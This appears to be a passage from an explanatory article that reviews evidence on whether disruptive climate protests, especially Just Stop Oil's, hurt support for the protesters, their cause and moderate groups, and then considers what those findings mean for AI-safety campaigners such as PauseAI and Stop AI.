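In other experiments, extreme tactics also reduced support for the protesters, but results differ on whether they reduced support for the cause. In the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, people who had read about tactics such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure were less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. These effects were larger for more extreme actions.

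By contrast, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, an experiment with a large American sample, compared a legal march with civil disobedience (breaking the law openly and without violence). Civil disobedience lowered support for the activists but not for their demand, an end to drilling for new oil and gas. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from two studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property. The extreme protest could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the movement or for climate action, though samples of that size could easily miss a small loss.

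### What happened around real protests

Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. It blocked oil depots and roads, interrupted sports events and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. It has been among the most unpopular and most thoroughly studied protest groups.

Just Stop Oil began its first big campaign on 1 April 2022 by blockading oil depots. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had the polling company YouGov survey about 2,000 British adults before the protests, about 2,000 more during them and a third sample on 19 April. In the third sample, 56% opposed the protests and 18% supported them, according to the lab's report, *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*.

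Support for the group's goals nevertheless didn't fall. The average score rose from 4.61 to 4.67, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect size was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.10, so any loss of support was probably tiny. Concern about climate change didn't change either. The share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but the evidence for an increase was weak once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

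The surveys had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, and Extinction Rebellion was protesting in the same weeks. News of the war in Ukraine also crowded out some coverage of the protests. The surveys would have missed any backlash that took longer than three weeks to develop.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) follows the group over three years and separately examines its effects on public opinion of its demand and of climate activism, on climate policy, and on the policing of protest. Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil (33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives). Yet concern about climate change stayed high throughout, and 82% of people, including 74% of 2019 Conservative voters, agreed it was an important issue.

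Public opinion moved against Just Stop Oil's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences, for a while. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. By February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Berglund and his colleagues blame the shift against a ban on the Conservative government, which was arguing that Britain needed its own oil and gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Conservative voters accounted for most of the shift, and few people knew what the group wanted. In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could state its demand with reasonable accuracy.

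That explanation is convincing, but it doesn't rule out that the protesters harmed their cause. The energy secretary attacked the Labour Party's policy on licences by calling the party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". If the attack worked, it was because voters disliked the group. Polls that ask about a policy without mentioning the protesters, as Social Change Lab's did, can't measure this kind of damage.

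Public support for punishing protesters can depend heavily on whether a survey names the group. When Berglund and colleagues asked about "non-violent but disruptive protest", only 29% of people favoured prison. In another survey, which asked about Just Stop Oil activists in particular, a majority welcomed harsh sentences. The government also cited the group's actions to justify new laws against protest. Police have mostly used those laws against Just Stop Oil, but they also apply to other campaigners, including lawful ones.

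Hostile coverage probably contributed to Just Stop Oil's unpopularity. Over two years, the Daily Mail, the British newspaper with the largest paid circulation, used "eco-zealots" in 32% of its articles mentioning the group. Sympathetic newspapers also wrote less about the group's demand over time. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly, compared with two of 34 in June 2023. By then the articles were mostly about how to stop the protests, an England cricketer who had carried one of the activists off the pitch, and the group's links with Labour.

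The group announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because it had achieved its demand, a ban on new licences, which the Labour government had adopted. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* also found that Germans became more worried about climate change after protests, with no statistically significant evidence that confrontational protests backfired. The increase was largest before most people were aware of what climate change might do. However, the study measured worry, and someone can worry more about the climate while turning against a particular remedy.

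### Why experiments and surveys disagree

In experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read about one protest or another, so they can be fairly sure that any difference in the answers comes from the description. But participants usually read one short, neutral account of a group they have never heard of and give their opinion immediately. Outside the laboratory, people hear about a group many times, often from a newspaper that has already taken sides, and also from friends, politicians and the group itself.

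*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* suggests that this difference explains much of the disagreement between experiments and surveys. A first encounter with a disruptive protest may mostly annoy people, and the annoyance may wear off as they get used to the group or stop paying attention. If so, both can be right, because experiments measure the first reaction and surveys measure what remains of it.

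Surveys have a different weakness, because other events are always happening at the same time as a protest. If a climate summit or a heatwave raised support for climate policy by as much as a blocked motorway lowered it, the poll would show no change.

The cause may matter as well as the method. According to Stanford's article, extreme protest is unlikely to change opinion on a subject that people have long debated in moral terms. British people had been arguing about climate change for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, so most had no need to base their views on the group's protests.

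### Can radical groups help moderate ones?

The *radical flank effect* is the change that a movement's radical groups cause in support for its moderate groups. Radical groups may raise that support by making the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or lower it by damaging the whole movement's reputation.

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" in 1984 in his study of the American civil rights movement. He found that as more radical Black organisations became active, white donors gave more money to moderate ones such as the NAACP. He counted Martin Luther King's organisation among the radical ones, which shows how much the label depends on the other groups in the movement.

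It's hard to establish the cause from historical cases, though. Radicals may turn to drastic tactics because a moderate group is already winning support and they want to stand out. Someone looking back might then wrongly credit the radicals with the moderates' success.

Simpson and colleagues avoided this problem by running two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a group whose tactics and demands varied at random, then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the climate experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

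The first group's violence increased support for the moderate group, whose average support score was 73.2 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69.3 among the rest. Those who had read about them also thought the moderate group's tactics were less radical, identified with it more and were more willing to sign its petition or attend its events. Support for climate policy didn't fall. The animal rights experiment had a similar result, and in both experiments support for the moderate group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to lift a group from 50% support to 56%.

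Only the first group's tactics consistently affected how people saw the moderate group. Its demands made little difference, perhaps because outsiders trust actions more than mission statements.

In the animal rights experiment, at least, the gain was much smaller than the radicals' own loss of about half a standard deviation. Simpson and colleagues also admit that their design favours a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which encouraged comparison. If weeks had passed, they might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones. Nobody in the experiment tried to persuade them that the two groups were the same, as a movement's opponents often do.

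The preprint on extreme climate tactics did not find the same effect. People who had read about extreme protests were no more supportive of a moderate climate group.

Social Change Lab looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again just after it. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

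People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The link was statistically significant but weak. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support, and awareness rose by only 0.21 points on average. Even if the protests caused this entire link, they would explain about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support for Friends of the Earth. The rest must have another cause, possibly COP27, the United Nations climate conference held during the same two weeks.

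The link may not be causal either. Someone who followed the news more closely that fortnight could have learned more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that if the conference explained everything, awareness of Just Stop Oil would also have gone with more support for climate policy, and it didn't. That is a fair point, but the result is disappointing for the campaigners. People who became more aware of the protests were, if anything, slightly less supportive of climate policy, though this could be chance.

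There were also signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policy among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who didn't. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people with different levels of awareness, but not when they looked at changes over the two weeks.

The German researchers found a similar split online. They used an AI model to classify attitudes towards Fridays for Future, which holds authorised marches, in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They then checked how these attitudes changed after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked traffic. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% on left-leaning sites and fell by 5% on right-leaning ones.

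Those effects were short-lived. Over longer periods, heavy coverage of Last Generation gave no advantage to Fridays for Future, whose support on left-leaning sites grew more slowly after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of its own marches. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, and some comments may come from automated accounts, so these figures are a poor measure of public opinion.

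The table sets out the findings for each of the three outcomes. A dash means that the findings above don't cover it.

| Evidence | View of the protesters | Support for the cause | Support for moderate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma*, six experiments | Fell in all six | Fell in five | – |
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | Fell | No change | Rose slightly |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, experiment | Fell | Fell | No rise |
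| *Out of the labs and into the streets*, experiment | Fell | No change | – |
| *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*, three surveys | 56% opposed the protests | No change | – |
| Social Change Lab, M25 survey | – | Rose, probably because of COP27 | Rose slightly |
| Berglund and colleagues, Just Stop Oil over three years | 16% favourable | Climate concern steady; support for the ban fell, then recovered | Unclear |
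| *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, German comments | – | – | Rose briefly on the left, fell briefly on the right |

### What carries over to AI

AI protesters have mostly used milder tactics than those in these studies. A hunger strike harms only the person fasting, so it barely fits the definition of an extreme protest in *The activist's dilemma*. Sit-ins at AI companies inconvenience employees, while the M25 protests stopped thousands of drivers who had nothing to do with oil. Social Change Lab suspects that blockades of oil depots did less harm to the cause than the motorway protests because they caused less trouble for the general public. By that reasoning, blocking a company's entrance would do less harm to the cause than blocking a bridge.

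The choice of target may also help protesters keep public support. Willer says that protesters may keep their moral standing when people see them as striking back at something immoral, such as a repressive dictatorship. AI companies are far less objectionable than that, but three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and blocking an entrance at OpenAI may offend fewer people than blocking one at a hospital.

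In other ways, AI campaigners are more vulnerable to losing support than climate campaigners. The public has had only a few years to form opinions about AI, and in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a few paragraphs from a politician shifted those opinions. People who have barely thought about a pause could judge it by the first person they see demanding one.

Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, whereas 92% of British adults said after the M25 campaign that they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Someone who first reads about Stop AI in a newspaper is much like a participant in an experiment, reacting immediately to an unfamiliar group. The experiments, which had more negative results than the surveys, may therefore be the better guide to how people will first react to AI protests, but a group that few people have heard of can't do much damage to national opinion.

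A positive radical flank effect is also less likely when few people know the groups. PauseAI can look moderate beside Stop AI only to someone who knows that they are different groups. Social Change Lab says the effect probably works best in large movements, where the distinction between moderates and radicals is much clearer. After the firebombing at Sam Altman's home, some headlines grouped PauseAI and Stop AI together or tied the suspect to a wider movement, so readers had little chance to make the comparison that helped moderates in the experiments.

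Simpson and colleagues think a moderate group could look better by contrast with radicals if it openly distances itself from them. PauseAI was right to condemn the attack publicly and to have a rule against breaking the law, and both may also benefit the group.

Finally, AI campaigners mostly lack salience, which depends more on attention than on approval. Berglund and colleagues found that news coverage of oil and gas licences rose and fell with coverage of Just Stop Oil, from 106 articles in March 2023 to 1,304 that August. The pattern did not hold in the months when the group got the most coverage, because reporting then focused on the protesters themselves. Some disruption may help an obscure group draw attention to its issue, but more disruption won't necessarily help more.

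### Quiet work or a mass movement

Campaigners disagree about whether to protest at all. For years, most people worried about catastrophic risks from AI worked behind the scenes as officials, policy experts or researchers at AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published after the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025, credits this "inside game" with some real results, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and safety testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act.

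Some of those results didn't last. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, started with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour the industry. Supporters of a mass movement conclude that experts can't win such a contest by giving advice. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, thinks insiders also trust the companies too much, treating some as "good guys" although they are all in the same race.

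Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, is the most prominent opponent of a popular movement for AI safety. He thinks the cause's two main assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He warns that it "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters".

Leicht predicts a negative radical flank effect, and the evidence for one is thin. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, even stone-throwing made the moderate group more popular. Public support for climate policy also held up through three years of protests by a group that few people liked, so the second of Leicht's assets may be more secure than he fears. The best evidence for his view is that support for Fridays for Future fell among commenters on right-leaning German sites, which is relevant because AI campaigners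 need Republicans as well as Democrats. None of these studies measured what legislators and their staff think, though, and an expert's credibility with them could suffer even if public opinion didn't change.

De Simone shares some of this worry. He wants PauseAI to keep its message bipartisan so that AI risk doesn't become a partisan issue in the United States, as climate change has. He says campaigners must avoid that "at all costs". Signs of polarisation after the M25 protests suggest that disruption could make it harder to keep support bipartisan.

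Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks a movement's radical flank can help or harm it, and that violence in particular can bring down the whole movement. She cites Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, as a success. The public disliked the group and it declared that it had failed, but home insulation became a much more prominent issue, and Rogers says moderate groups then won policy changes.

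Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike because he thought a short, legal PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore. He says protesters put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Joseph Miller of PauseAI instead takes as his model the campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. That campaign took 20 years to get from its first committee to the Act of 1807, which is longer than many AI campaigners think they have.

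Miller's example suggests that campaigners don't have to choose between protest and quiet work. Berglund and colleagues cite research on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements finding that protest rarely changed policy by itself, but could contribute when public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies. Public opinion already favours AI campaigners on the pace of development, but politicians willing to act on it are scarcer. The people who do the quiet work are the ones to find them.

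Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known insiders, have changed their minds about public persuasion, which they long treated as a distraction from research. They met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco march in March. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports this and mentions an earlier survey of 17 AI safety experts, in which "being too insular" was among the most common criticisms of their own field.

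### One demand or many

Campaigners who want a mass movement disagree about what it should ask for. Some want to focus only on the danger of extinction and the demand for a pause, while others want to join forces with workers, parents and opponents of data centres.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, wants a coalition because he argues that a cause without much money needs powerful allies. He says talk of extinction among rich men in San Francisco won't "get hundreds of people to show up to a protest". In his view, lost jobs, surveillance and data centres are symptoms of the same problem, that a few investors and executives answer to nobody. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but believes campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that issue.

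They have some evidence for this. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children also did better than messages about extinction in the experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues, though the foundation was involved in that experiment too. Extinction also came last among the risks reported in the ABC poll, which was independent.

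Leicht objects that a movement about everything will eventually drop extinction, the risk that matters most to him, and that popular demands such as a moratorium on data centres don't always make good policy. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, also expects disagreements over facts, and says the two sides disagree about the water that data centres use.

Leicht's side can also cite news coverage. When a coalition has many grievances, reporters choose which ones to cover, as they did in New York on the day of Anthropic's share sale.

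But having a single demand doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Just Stop Oil put much of its demand in its name, yet 93% of people in the small survey couldn't describe that demand accurately. The conditional pause that Trazzi's group wants is much harder to fit on a banner, and people could mistake it for a ban on chatbots.

Rogers thinks the climate movement can include such varied groups because they share one overall goal, to limit warming. Screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear extinction share no such goal. PauseAI US tries to address this by welcoming people with any worry about AI as long as they support its solution. This keeps its demand clear, but it will lose people who want only a smaller electricity bill or a contract that protects their job.

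Turnout so far only partly supports McCoy. The council meeting on a data centre in New Brunswick drew more than 300 people, but Irreplaceable's October rally outside OpenAI, also a coalition effort, drew only about two dozen. Broadening the message may matter less than giving people a local decision they can still change, as New Brunswick residents had.
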